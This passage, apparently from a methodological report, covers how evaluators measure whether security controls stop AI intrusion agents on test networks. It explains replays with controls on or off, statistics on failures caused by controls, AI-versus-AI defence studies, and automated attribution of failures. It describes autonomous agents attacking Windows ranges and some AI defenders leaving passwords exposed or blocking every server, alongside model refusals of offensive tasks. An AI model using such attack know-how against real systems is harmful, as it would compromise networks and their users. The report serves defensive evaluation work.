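| Fails | Succeeds | The control caused the failure |
| Fails | Fails | Something else also stops the command, perhaps a second control |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The original failure was a passing fault, or the restored state differs from the original |
| Succeeds | Fails | The restoration is faulty, or switching off the control broke something the command needs |

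Evaluators need the control-on replay even though the original run already failed with the control on, because without it they can't separate the effect of the control from the effect of restoring the range.

A recorded command may contain a session number or login token that is no longer valid after the restoration. The script must substitute the current value, or the command will fail for a new reason. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched the original in printed output, database changes and score. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched. Of the 29 mismatches under the documented settings, 25 first differed in the text giving a login token's expiry time. Of those 25, 24 still ended with the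 same database and score, so requiring identical text would have ruled out usable replays.

Loose checks can mislead too. Two reconstructions of one AppWorld run passed all the checks. When the researchers then logged out and sent a request with an older login token, one reconstruction accepted it and the other refused it. In the one that refused, the older token happened to be identical to the current one, which the logout had cancelled. A replayed Windows logon could similarly fail because its ticket has expired. Liu and Lu record each comparison as a match, a difference or unknown, so a replay that breaks off halfway does not count as evidence either way.

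If the control has an audit mode, evaluators can use that in place of "off".

Some controls are hard to switch off at the right moment. Windows applies changes to Credential Guard and LSA protection only after a restart, which ends the agent's sessions and clears the credentials it was trying to read from memory. Evaluators therefore need two saved states, one with the feature on and one with it off, and the same accounts must have logged on in both. For a control that acted earlier, such as an automatic password change, they need a state saved before the change.

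### Free continuation

Even if the replayed command succeeds, the agent may get no further. A free continuation tests whether removing the block changes the rest of the run. The scaffold restores the machines and the agent's history, and the model then chooses its own next steps.

If the control stays off until the end of the run, the comparison measures everything the control does from that point on, including its effect on routes the agent would otherwise avoid. To measure the effect of a single block, evaluators can replay the recorded command with the control off, add the new output to the agent's history, and switch the control back on before the agent continues.

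An agent may act differently each time, even from the same state. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, repeated 536 failed runs of multi-agent language-model systems with the model's randomness setting at zero. Complete re-runs reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. When the researchers replayed the recorded steps up to a chosen point and let the system continue from there, the same failure recurred 81% of the time, so about one continuation in five ended differently with nothing changed. A different ending was not necessarily a success, and even three complete re-runs turned at most 7% of the failed cases into successes.

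*DoVer* (2025) describes a debugging method that turns a guess about the cause of a failure into an edit, replays the run from the suspected step and compares the result with the original. Because runs vary, one such comparison can't separate the effect of the edit from chance. *VERSE* counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. An unchanged agent that succeeds one time in five would succeed twice in a row only 4% of the time.

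In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use a placebo to control for chance. They replace one action in a failed run and let the same agent continue five times. For the placebo, they repeat the original action, let the agent continue another five times, and subtract this success rate from the first. The placebo matters even for failures that look repeatable. Their pool contained 78 failures on tasks that the agent had also failed in most fresh attempts. They dropped 16 of these because the agent succeeded in at least two of five continuations when restarted with nothing changed.

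In a test of defences, the control-on continuations serve as the comparison group, and they have to be newly run. The original failed run should not be included, because evaluators chose it for having failed.

### Whether the restored state is the same

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested saved states of an agent benchmark, using a fixed program in place of the model. The benchmark made tools fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. In all 24 states, copies restored from the same snapshot behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools would fail. Once they saved and restored that position too, all 24 matched the original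 run.

Comparing restored copies only with one another is therefore not enough. Evaluators should let the original run continue past the save point and compare a restored copy with it. They should also compare more than the final score, which was the same in all of these tests and would have hidden the problem.

When a re-run replays recorded commands, every relevant output should match the original. For a free continuation, the restored range only has to give each outcome the same probability as the original range did. Exact agreement may be impossible anyway with a model that runs on its developer's servers.

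An intrusion range has more to restore than most benchmarks do. Evaluators have to save all the machines at the same moment, because a domain controller restored to 10:00 and a server restored to 10:05 may hold different versions of a password that changed in between. If the restored machines then sync to the current time, Kerberos tickets that were valid at the save point may already have expired. The EDR vendor's cloud service is outside the snapshot, so restoring the machines does not reset it.

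### Known-good attacks and known-blocked actions

Evaluators can use two checks to tell whether a re-run is informative. The first is a known-good attack, a script they have written and tested that completes the path under test when the control is off. If the script fails, the path is broken, and the agent's failure there isn't evidence about the control either way. The second is a known-blocked action, a harmless action that the control should refuse, like those used to check the logging before a run. It should fail with the control on and succeed with the control off.

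Benchmarks use similar checks. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that had broken into a machine could keep their access after events such as restarts. People wrote a reference solution for each of the 203 core tasks, which showed that every task was solvable. Canale and Soulis checked 720 generated tasks with two programs: one that knew the right answers passed every task, and one that did nothing failed every task.

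In one of the tests with AI defenders that Mayoral-Vilches reports, a small model called alias2-mini defended a range, and the attacker took no machines in more than four and a half hours. But the defender had put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of on the firewalls it was supposed to protect. Mayoral-Vilches credits the result mainly to strong passwords and limits on repeated logons that were already in place. Trying a known-blocked action, such as a harmless connection that the new rules should have refused, would have exposed the misplaced rules within minutes.

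Evaluators also need to check that legitimate users can still work. On a 30-machine range in the same paper, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags with no defence in place. When defenders set the firewall on every machine to drop traffic by default, every server became unreachable and the attacker captured none. If ordinary users couldn't reach the servers either, the defence stopped the attacker only by causing an outage.

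### The share of failures due to a control

Suppose evaluators restore the same state many times and give the agent a fixed budget to complete one attack step. Let p0 be its success rate with the control off, and p1 its success rate with the control on. Of the failures under the control, the share that would otherwise have been successes is

(p0 − p1) / (1 − p1).

To see why, suppose we could do each run twice, once with the control on and once with it off, changing nothing else. If the control never helps the attacker, every run that succeeds with it on also succeeds with it off. The runs that succeed only with the control off are then p0 − p1 of the total. They are among the runs that fail with the control on, which are 1 − p1 of the total.

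If the agent succeeds in 12 of 20 runs with the control off and 2 of 20 with it on, the share of failures due to the control is (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 56%. That is 10 of the 18 failed runs, and the other 8 would have failed anyway. We can't tell from the formula which 10 they were.

With so few runs, the estimate is rough. The share is also equal to 1 minus the ratio of the two failure rates, here 1 − 0.4/0.9, which gives a simple way to calculate an interval. If f0 of n0 runs fail with the control off and f1 of n1 fail with it on, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

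√(1/f0 − 1/n0 + 1/f1 − 1/n1).

With 8 of 20 and 18 of 20 failures, the standard error of the log of the ratio of failure rates is 0.28, and the 95% interval for the share is about 22% to 75%. With 100 runs on each side and the same failure rates, the interval would be 43% to 65%. The approximation is poor when there are very few failures, and it assumes that the runs are independent.

This estimate can be used to check the verdicts. Suppose the logs contain a matched block record for 17 of the 18 failures, but the interval for failures due to the control is roughly 4 to 13. The control probably did block all 17 attempts, but in several of them the agent would have failed at a later obstacle anyway. The verdicts for those attempts correctly record a block, but it would be wrong to infer from them that the control changed the result.

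The formula assumes that the control never helps the attacker, which is not always true. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests between attacking and defending agents, a defender's hardening script left a readable password in a temporary folder, where the attacker found it. In 8 of 10 tests on one range, attackers took over Velociraptor, a program the defenders used to manage their machines. If a control can help some attempts and hinder others, the formula gives only a lower limit. The upper limit is p0 / (1 − p1), or 100% if that is smaller. In the example with 20 runs each, ignoring sampling error, the share would lie between 56% and 67%.

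Chen and colleagues ran five agents on the same 128 tasks with and without security controls, such as checks on software signatures. A task counted as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three tries. The last column shows the formula applied to their results.

| Agent | Successes, controls off | Successes, controls on | Fall in successes | Share of failures due to the controls |
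|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 | 17 | 67% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 14 | 73% | 33% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 | 13 | 70% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 | 11 | 74% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24 | 7 | 71% | 14% |

The controls cut every agent's successes by roughly the same proportion, but they account for only 14% of Kimi K2.6's failures and about a third of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Kimi K2.6 failed most of the tasks even without the controls, so they had fewer successes to prevent. Because a low share of failures can reflect a weak agent rather than weak controls, evaluators should also report the fall in successes. These figures describe the controls as a group, since different tasks had different ones.

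### Overlapping controls

When two controls back each other up, like the two firewalls in the earlier case, switching off one at a time can make both look useless. These results are invented and assume 20 runs with each combination.

| Network firewall rule | Server firewall rule | Successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 |
| Off | On | 1 |
| On | Off | 2 |
| Off | Off | 13 |

Tested alone, the network rule appears to cause none of the failures and the server rule about 5%. Together they cause about 63%.

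Controls on alternative routes produce the opposite error. Mayoral-Vilches describes a six-machine range with two web servers that had the same flaw. When defenders protected only one of these servers, the attacker came in through the other and captured four of six flags, but it captured none when they protected all six machines. If evaluators re-ran the fully protected range with either web server's protection off, the attacker would probably get in. Each server's protection would then seem to account for most of the effect, and the two shares could add up to more than 100%.

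The number of combinations doubles with each control. Five controls have 32 combinations, and 20 runs of each would make 640 runs. Evaluators can avoid most of these by using exact replays first, which are much cheaper than free continuations:

1. Replay the command with all the controls off. If it still fails, none of them was necessary for the failure.
2. If it succeeds, restore the state and switch off only the control that blocked the original attempt.
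3. If the command fails again, look for a new block record, switch off that control as well, and repeat until the command succeeds.
4. Switch each of these controls back on alone, to find out which of them can stop the command without the others.

Free continuations are then needed only for combinations of controls that need a joint test. Two controls need one if both can act on the same step, if a block by one appears when the other is off, or if, according to the vendor's documentation, one makes the other redundant. They also need one if the command fails with either control off alone but succeeds with both off. This applies even when the logs contain no second block record, because a control may block a command without logging it.

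### Random order and clean resets

If evaluators do all the control-on runs in one week and all the control-off runs in the next, any change between the two weeks will look like an effect of the control. The developer may have updated the model. The EDR vendor may also have updated its product, as the swings in Defender's automatic containment suggest.

A better design is to pair the runs, one with the control on and one with it off, in random order within each pair. A slow change then affects both sides about equally. Evaluators should fix the number of pairs in advance, because stopping as soon as the difference looks large will exaggerate it. The person who decides whether to exclude a faulty run should not know whether the control was on.

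Random order does not remove the effects of one run on the next. *VERSE* starts every replay in a fresh container, an isolated software environment. On a Windows range, the equivalent is to restore all the machines, release isolated machines and contained accounts, and clear old alerts from the console. The next step is to run the known-good attack script. If the script behaves differently from one reset to the next, something has survived the reset.

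### From attempts to runs

Forty blocked attempts may involve anywhere from one to forty separate obstacles. Chen and colleagues found that when a security policy blocked a command, agents often mistook the block for an ordinary command error and kept retrying with small changes. Treating those retries as independent would make any confidence interval much too narrow. It is safer to group attempts at the same step against the same control, and to use the number of runs as the sample size.

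A control's block rate should include only the attempts that reached it. In one test on the 30-machine range, a defender protected a database server, and the attacker captured 20 flags, the same number as without any defence. The attacker never reached that part of the network, so the unchanged score doesn't show how well the server was protected.

The same applies to whole runs. Suppose that 8 of 20 runs reach a control in each condition. Of those 8, 5 succeed with the control off and 1 succeeds with it on. The control then accounts for 4 of all 19 failures in the control-on condition, or 21%, but for 4 of the 7 failures among runs that reached it, or 57%. Both figures are correct, and a report should make clear which one it gives. The 57% is reliable only if the control did not affect whether the agent reached it. If some agents noticed the control and stayed away, leaving out their runs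 hides the deterrence.

When a run exhausts its budget, evaluators should first check whether the agent had already reached the goal. If it hadn't, the final result is unknown because the run was cut short. Of Canale and Soulis's worker runs, 31 hit the step limit, and 26 of those had already completed the task without ending the session.

Excluding such runs can hide the effect of a control that slows the agent down, because more control-on runs will hit the limit. In the earlier example, suppose that 6 of the 18 control-on failures ran out of budget and that no control-off run did. At that budget, the control's share of the failures is still 56%. With a larger budget, any number of those 6 runs might have succeeded. If all of them had, p1 would be 40% and the share would fall to 33%.

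Evaluators should normally exclude and repeat runs that end because of a fault in the test environment. On one practice network, Mayoral-Vilches lost 8 of 10 runs with Claude Opus 4.5 to dropped VPN connections and tools that hung. Before excluding a run like that, evaluators should check that a control didn't cause the fault.

Some failures will remain unresolved. Suppose controls caused 14 of 40 failures, 16 had other causes and 10 are unresolved. Controls then caused between 35% of the 40 failures (14, if they caused none of the unresolved ones) and 60% (24, if they caused all of them), provided the other 30 verdicts are right.

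Dropping the unresolved failures would give 14 of 30, or 47%. That figure is reliable only if the unresolved failures have the same mix of causes as the rest, which is unlikely because failures caused by silent controls often go unresolved. Re-runs are a better way to narrow the range. If evaluators re-run six of the ten and find that controls caused four, the range becomes 45% to 55%. Re-running a random sample of the settled failures is also worthwhile, because confident verdicts can be wrong.

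### Two studies with AI defenders

The studies by Mayoral-Vilches and by Balassone and colleagues used the same two ranges, supplied by the company CYBER RANGES. The enterprise range models a technology company, and the military range models a healthcare provider and a government agency, each behind its own firewalls. Both studies compare the outcomes of whole runs, so a difference in outcomes could have several explanations.

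Balassone and colleagues ran ten tests on each range. The attackers imitated five state-backed hacking groups, and two models acted as defenders. All ten tests on the enterprise range ended in compromise, and all ten on the military range ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The researchers conclude that the layout of the network determined the outcome.

But the ranges differed in more than layout. The enterprise range had preset passwords on its firewalls and monitoring tools, and some of its services shared passwords. On the military range, the servers that attackers reached first had strong passwords and limited repeated logons. There was also only one network of each kind, so the ten tests on each range are not independent tests of its layout. Every test had an AI defender, so the study has no baseline for measuring what the defenders added.

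The time limit would probably have kept the attackers from taking the whole military range even if nobody had defended it. They had about five and a half hours. In the earlier study, an unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the whole range, and it took only three firewalls in its first session, which lasted just over four hours.

The clean split also depends on how the researchers classified two tests. They counted the enterprise network as compromised when an attacker got no further than two firewalls. They counted an attacker that took over two hosts on the military range as having failed, because it broke in after the defender's session had ended. They called a third test, also on the military range, a draw because the attack crashed the range's console. Under the rules for whole runs, evaluators would repeat both military tests.

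Evaluators could separate the effects of network layout and passwords by testing the enterprise range with only internal firewalls added, with only the passwords changed, and with both changes. The comparison between the two defenders is already better controlled, since both faced the same five types of attacker on the same network. On the enterprise range, attackers took an average of 4.6 hosts when Claude Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was. Balassone and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to alias2-mini's failure to change the preset passwords. Evaluators could test that explanation by restoring the range, changing only those passwords and running the attackers with no defender.

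In the earlier study, the attacker conquered the enterprise range in 4 hours 11 minutes without a defender and in 12 hours 9 minutes against Claude Opus 4.6. It compromised 11 hosts without a defender and 6 with one. The undefended figures come from the better of the attacker's two undefended sessions. The other lasted 5 hours 4 minutes and also ended with 6 hosts, because some workstations had crashed. The drop from 11 hosts to 6 is no larger than the difference between the two undefended sessions.

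The threefold delay is better evidence because its mechanism is clear. The defender changed the domain's passwords, and the attacker had to look for a new one, which it eventually found in the defender's own monitoring logs. But the agent's memory loss may have added to the delay. Mayoral-Vilches reports that in sessions of more than eight hours, the history neared the model's limit and the scaffold's summaries lost credentials and scan results, so agents rescanned known machines and retried routes they had already completed.

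The defence may have caused this context saturation. Without the defender, the run would probably have ended before the eight-hour mark, with the agent's history intact. If so, the whole delay is a real effect of the defence on this agent, but an agent with a better memory would lose less time. Evaluators could estimate the difference by adding up the time the agent spent on repeated scans, or by re-running both conditions with a model that can hold the whole history.

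## How reliable automated attribution is

Re-running every failed attempt or reading its records closely takes too long, so evaluators may have a language model assign the verdicts. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from ordinary agents that answer questions or write code. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts identified the mistake in each of 184 failed runs. This took them 84 hours, or nearly half an hour a run, although two-thirds of the runs had ten steps or fewer.

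### What the model receives and returns

*CoLFA* (2026) describes a prompt for finding the mistake in a transcript. The prompt contains the task, the outcome, an overview of the run, the detailed records, the judging criteria and the answer format. The criteria require the model to distinguish the step that introduced an error from later steps that passed it on, and from errors the agents corrected. The model returns one step number and a brief explanation.

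On a defended network, the model needs evidence from outside the transcript as well. For each failed attempt, the evaluator would supply:

- the tool call, raw output and exit code, with the turns just before them
- the log entries that the join found, each with an ID and the keys on which it matched
- the controls that could have acted, and the mode each was in at the time
- the coverage record, which shows what the machines were not logging
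- the definitions of the five verdicts and the rules for choosing between them

The model would return a verdict, the name of any control, the grade of evidence, the IDs of the entries it relied on, and the most likely alternative. Fixed fields are easier to check than a paragraph of explanation. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), Claude filled in 38 fields for each failed run, choosing from set lists of values. Any field that named a step had to point to a specific place in the run, and a program checked the finished records for invalid values. In a pilot on 20 runs, there were 14 points where the lists did not fit what had happened, so evaluators should expect to revise their own lists.

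When the model cites log entries, a program can confirm that the entries exist, concern the right connection, and record blocks rather than audit events. For example, it can reject a verdict that cites event 1122 as proof of a block, because that event is the audit entry for an attack surface reduction rule. A person still has to judge whether a genuine entry supports the verdict, but can use the citation to find it.

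*CoLFA*'s prompt requires the model to choose one of the listed steps. A model forced to choose will guess at doubtful cases, as people do, so evaluators should allow the answer "unresolved" and say when to use it, for example when the coverage record has a gap at the time of the attempt. They should also report how often the model gives that answer, because a model can avoid mistakes by leaving every difficult case unresolved.

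The model may also refuse to read about an attack. OpenAI flagged the first prompt that Zhang and colleagues used under its usage policy, even though their runs had nothing to do with hacking. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 of its attempts at offensive exercises, and that refusals affected 5 of its 93 attempts at defensive investigations. Evaluators should count a refusal as a missing verdict, not as "unresolved", because a refusal does not indicate how clear the evidence was.

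### Finding the mistake in a transcript

The 184 runs that the experts labelled make up a benchmark called Who&When. In 126 of them, a program had assembled a team of agents for the task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and some are more than 100 steps long. The method under test has to name the agent responsible for the failure and the "decisive error". This is the earliest step where a correct action, with the later steps adjusted to follow from it, would have turned the failure into a success.

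Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in three ways. In the all-at-once method, they gave the model the whole run and asked which agent made the mistake and at which step. In the step-by-step method, they gave it one step at a time and stopped at the first step it labeled a mistake. In binary search, they asked which half of the run contained the mistake, then repeated the question for that half until one step was left. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over tests in which the model had the right answer to the task and tests in which it did not.

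| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, hand-built system | Step, generated teams | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Binary search | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole run helped the model identify the responsible agent but not the step. On the generated teams, it picked the right step less often than chance would. On the longest runs, all three methods found the right step almost 0% of the time. Totals across runs were more reliable than individual answers. On the hand-built system, every method correctly identified the agent that was most often responsible, though this is an easy test because the system has only five agents.

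Those scores were superseded in June 2026, when *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported 46.0% step accuracy on the generated teams and 29.1% on the hand-built system. FALAT first works out how the task should go without looking at the intermediate steps, because a run can seem consistent when every step builds on the same early error. It then marks suspicious steps and labels how they are related, for example whether a later step repeats, corrects or ignores an earlier one. It drops the steps whose effects never reached the final answer and, for up to three of those that remain, assesses whether correcting the step would have produced the right result.

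*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also traces how information passes from step to step. It found the exact step in 52.7% of all 184 runs and the right agent in 72.3%. The best of seven other methods, using the same model, found the step in 43.5%.

Automated attribution is hard partly because the consequences of a mistake can look worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "downstream contamination". For example, an intrusion agent might miscopy a password at turn 40 and have thirty logons refused from turn 60 onwards. A method that scores each step separately will probably identify one of the refusals as the mistake. The paper's method, SOAP, scores each step from a small model's internal activity, then increases each step's score by a share of the scores of later steps that drew on that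 step.

Newer models also perform much better with plain prompting. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them in October.

| Method | Step accuracy, generated teams | Step accuracy, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| FALAT, best configurations | 46.0% | 29.1% |
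| SOAP, with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompting | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompting | 52.4% | 35.7% |

The table omits DeFA because its 52.7% score covers both groups together. The scores come from different subsets of the runs, so small differences between them mean little. Claude Opus 4.8's 39.3% is 11 correct answers out of 28, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 24% to 58%.

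Part of the shortfall may come from how models answer. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small open models, and the classifiers located the mistake more often than the models did in their written answers.

The labels are uncertain too. The three experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) that annotators cannot check whether a step was decisive, because they cannot obtain the correct action and continue the run from there. They add that several errors often combine to cause a failure. In the study by Wang and colleagues, when Claude looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, it chose the experts' step in only 40 of 88 runs and an earlier step in 37.

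### Why the scores do not carry over to defended networks

These benchmarks assume that an agent made a mistake at some step. On a defended network, a well-made attempt can fail because a control worked. In the worked example, attempt A failed because a firewall rule dropped its connection. A method built for Who&When would still have to label a step as the mistake, perhaps the connection itself.

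The definition of a decisive error does not fit such cases either, because it depends on whether a different action by the agent would have succeeded. If another server was unprotected, trying the protected one could count as the decisive error even though the agent had no way to know it was protected. If the controls blocked every route, no different action would have succeeded, so the run has no decisive error. An exact replay avoids both problems because it changes the control instead of the agent's action.

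Who&When has no label for a fault in the test environment, though such faults occurred. Wang and colleagues searched the raw text of the runs and found that 26 of the 58 runs from the hand-built system crashed after the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these runs, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark's labels attribute all 25 failures to an agent, and in 21 of them that agent is not the orchestrator. The blamed agents may well have made mistakes before the crash, so the labels aren't necessarily wrong. But a method can score well on these runs without detecting that the test software failed.

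The evaluator's task is easier in one respect, because they already know which attempt failed and only need its cause, but models are worse at naming the type of error than at finding it. On 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators inserted the errors deliberately, DeFA found the step with the error 80.3% of the time but chose the right category at most 41.0% of the time. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with plain prompting scored 2% to 4% on one measure of classifying failures and 18% to 21% on the other.

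A model could be more or less accurate with the five verdicts than on these benchmarks. Choosing among five is easier than choosing among the 14 categories of error that *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts in Who&When Pro. But the model has to weigh log entries as well as the transcript, which none of these benchmarks test.

### Searching the logs

In April 2026, Chona and colleagues tested whether models could find an attack in Windows logs without hints. They shifted the times in recordings of 106 attack procedures, disguised the names of machines and users, and combined the recordings into simulated campaigns. For each campaign, the model had to use SQL to search a database of 75,000 to 135,000 records and submit the exact time of every malicious event. The answer key came from Sigma rules, which describe suspicious log entries in a standard format.

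Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models, but it flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no run by any model found them all. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every attack tactic, such as lateral movement. Claude Opus 4.6 did this for 5 of 13 tactics and the other models for none. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a larger round with 11 models and more than 880 runs, in which no model passed either. Each search was limited to 50 queries.

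Models do much better with specific questions. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests models with questions about 57 tables of Microsoft security logs, and the best model at the time earned a reward of 0.606. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points for 31 questions about two simulated incidents, according to Kassianik and colleagues. But the logs and questions had been public for years, and the same model earned 50.0% when given only the questions. Claude Fable 5's scores are better evidence of skill with logs, since it earned 14.6% without them and 88.4% with them.

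Evaluators should therefore let a program do the join and then ask the model a narrow question, such as whether any of eight entries records a block of this connection. They shouldn't ask it to search the whole range's logs for signs that a control acted. The 3.8% is probably too low an estimate of how often a model would find one block record, because a known attempt supplies a time, an address and often an account to search for. Even so, if the join returned nothing and the model reports no block, that is not good evidence that no block record exists.

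### Testing the model on known causes

Evaluators can best learn how often a model is wrong on a particular range by seeding some runs with failures whose cause they know.

| Seeded failure | Correct verdict | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A firewall rule drops a valid logon and logs the block | Named control | Missing a clear block |
| A rule in audit mode logs a program, which then fails because a file it needs is missing from the range | Test environment | Reading an audit entry as a block |
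| A tool connects, then crashes because of a bug | Tools | Blaming whatever control is nearby |
| The agent mistypes a password just as an unrelated block appears in the log | The agent | Trusting a coincidence |
| Credential Guard hides a password from a working tool | Named control, marked "inferred" | Overlooking controls that log nothing |
| A connection times out while logging is off | Unresolved | Guessing |

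The evaluators have to introduce each fault in the component it is supposed to come from. A command that the harness corrupts counts as a tool fault, so they can include an agent error by using a recorded run in which the agent wrote the bad command itself.

Inserted errors can be easier to recognise than natural ones. Duan and colleagues' method, RecordRoute, learns from labelled failures and compares the wording of the steps within each run. It found 90.9% of the inserted errors in the Who&When Pro benchmark but only 27.1% of the natural errors in another benchmark, TraceElephant. Run length and the amount of training data also contribute to the gap, because TraceElephant's runs are over four times as long on average and far fewer. But RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the inserted errors when the researchers hid the words that carried the content, so it may have learned what inserted errors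 look like. On runs from agent software that it hadn't seen in training, it found 49.0% of the errors, no better than always choosing the last step.

Evaluators therefore need to test the model on natural failures as well. Two people should label a random sample of them, without seeing each other's verdicts, the model's verdicts or the list of seeded failures. They can then settle their differences by discussion, as the Who&When experts did, or by re-running the attempt. The report should state how closely their initial labels agreed, since that shows how clear the evidence and the rules were.

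Two raters can often agree by chance when one verdict is very common, so evaluators usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, alongside raw agreement. Suppose two people agree on 82 of 100 attempts, and each attributes 45 to a named control, 30 to the agent, 10 to the tools and 5 to the test environment, and marks 10 "unresolved". Choosing independently at those rates, they would agree 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.10² = 31.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.315) / (1 − 0.315), or about 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

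A single accuracy figure hides which causes the model confuses. The table shows invented results for 200 failures with known causes.

| True cause | Model: control | Model: agent | Model: tools | Model: environment | Model: unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 80 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 100 |
| Agent | 3 | 43 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| Tools | 2 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 4 | 25 |

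The model is right in 152 cases, or 76%. It wrongly attributes 20% of the environment faults to a control but only 6% of the agent's errors, so it will overstate the defences' effectiveness most on an unreliable range. The 20% is a rough figure because it comes from only 25 environment faults, and evaluators who depend on it should seed more.

### Correcting the share of failures due to controls

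Evaluators can use the model's known sensitivity and specificity to correct its totals. Sensitivity is the share of control-caused failures that the model attributes to a control (80 of 100 in the table). Specificity is the share of other failures that it does not attribute to a control (90 of 100). "Unresolved" counts as not attributing the failure to a control, both in the table and in the real runs.

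If t is the true share of failures due to controls, the share that the model reports will on average be

sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t).

The first part is the real blocks that the model recognises, and the second is the other failures that it wrongly credits to controls. Solving for t gives

t = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in this way and traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. If the model attributes 50% of failures to controls, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the corrected share is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%. Out of 200 failures, about 114 were therefore due to controls. The model would correctly attribute about 91 of those to controls, along with about 9 of the other 86 by mistake, for a total of 100.

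The correction can also lower the share. If the model attributes 15% of failures to controls, the corrected share is about 7%, because most of the blocks it reports are false. With these error rates, missed blocks and false blocks cancel out when controls cause a third of the failures. An observed share below 10% would give a negative corrected share, which would mean that the low figure is due to chance or that the error rates don't apply to these runs.

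The corrected figure is less precise than the observed one because the error rates are estimates too. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the observed share, the standard error of the corrected share is approximately

√(V(p) + (1 − t)² V(c) + t² V(s)) / (s + c − 1),

where V(p), V(c) and V(s) are the squared standard errors of the three estimates. With 200 real failures and the 200 seeded ones in the table, the 95% interval for the 57% is about 45% to 69%. The uncertainty in sensitivity contributes about three times as much to the squared error as the uncertainty in specificity, so more seeded blocks would help more than the same number of other seeded failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for dividing the labelled cases between the two groups so as to narrow the interval.

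This correction cannot make up for a poor labeller. It becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.55, a change of two percentage points in the observed share moves the corrected share by 13 points.

The interval also assumes that the failures are independent, but failures from the same run often share a cause. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers are similar, and many pairs likewise come from the same paper. To calculate their interval, the researchers drew whole papers at random 10,000 times, varying the model's error rates and repeating the correction each time. Evaluators of a range can do the same with whole runs.

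That study also assumes that the error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs. On a range, they can vary with the mix of causes. Suppose environment faults make up 80% of the real failures that controls did not cause, and agent errors and tool faults make up 10% each. At the rates in the table, the model would wrongly attribute about 17% of these failures to controls, instead of 10%. The same observed share of 50% would then mean a true share of 52%, not 57%.

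Having people label a random sample of the real failures avoids this assumption. Suppose people attribute 55% of the sample to controls, while the model attributes 48% of the sample and 50% of all the failures to them. The simplest estimate adds the difference between the model's two figures (50% − 48% = 2 points) to the people's 55%, giving 57%. A refinement, PPI++, multiplies those two points by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. This method relies on the people being right, so the sample should include re-runs wherever their verdicts differ.
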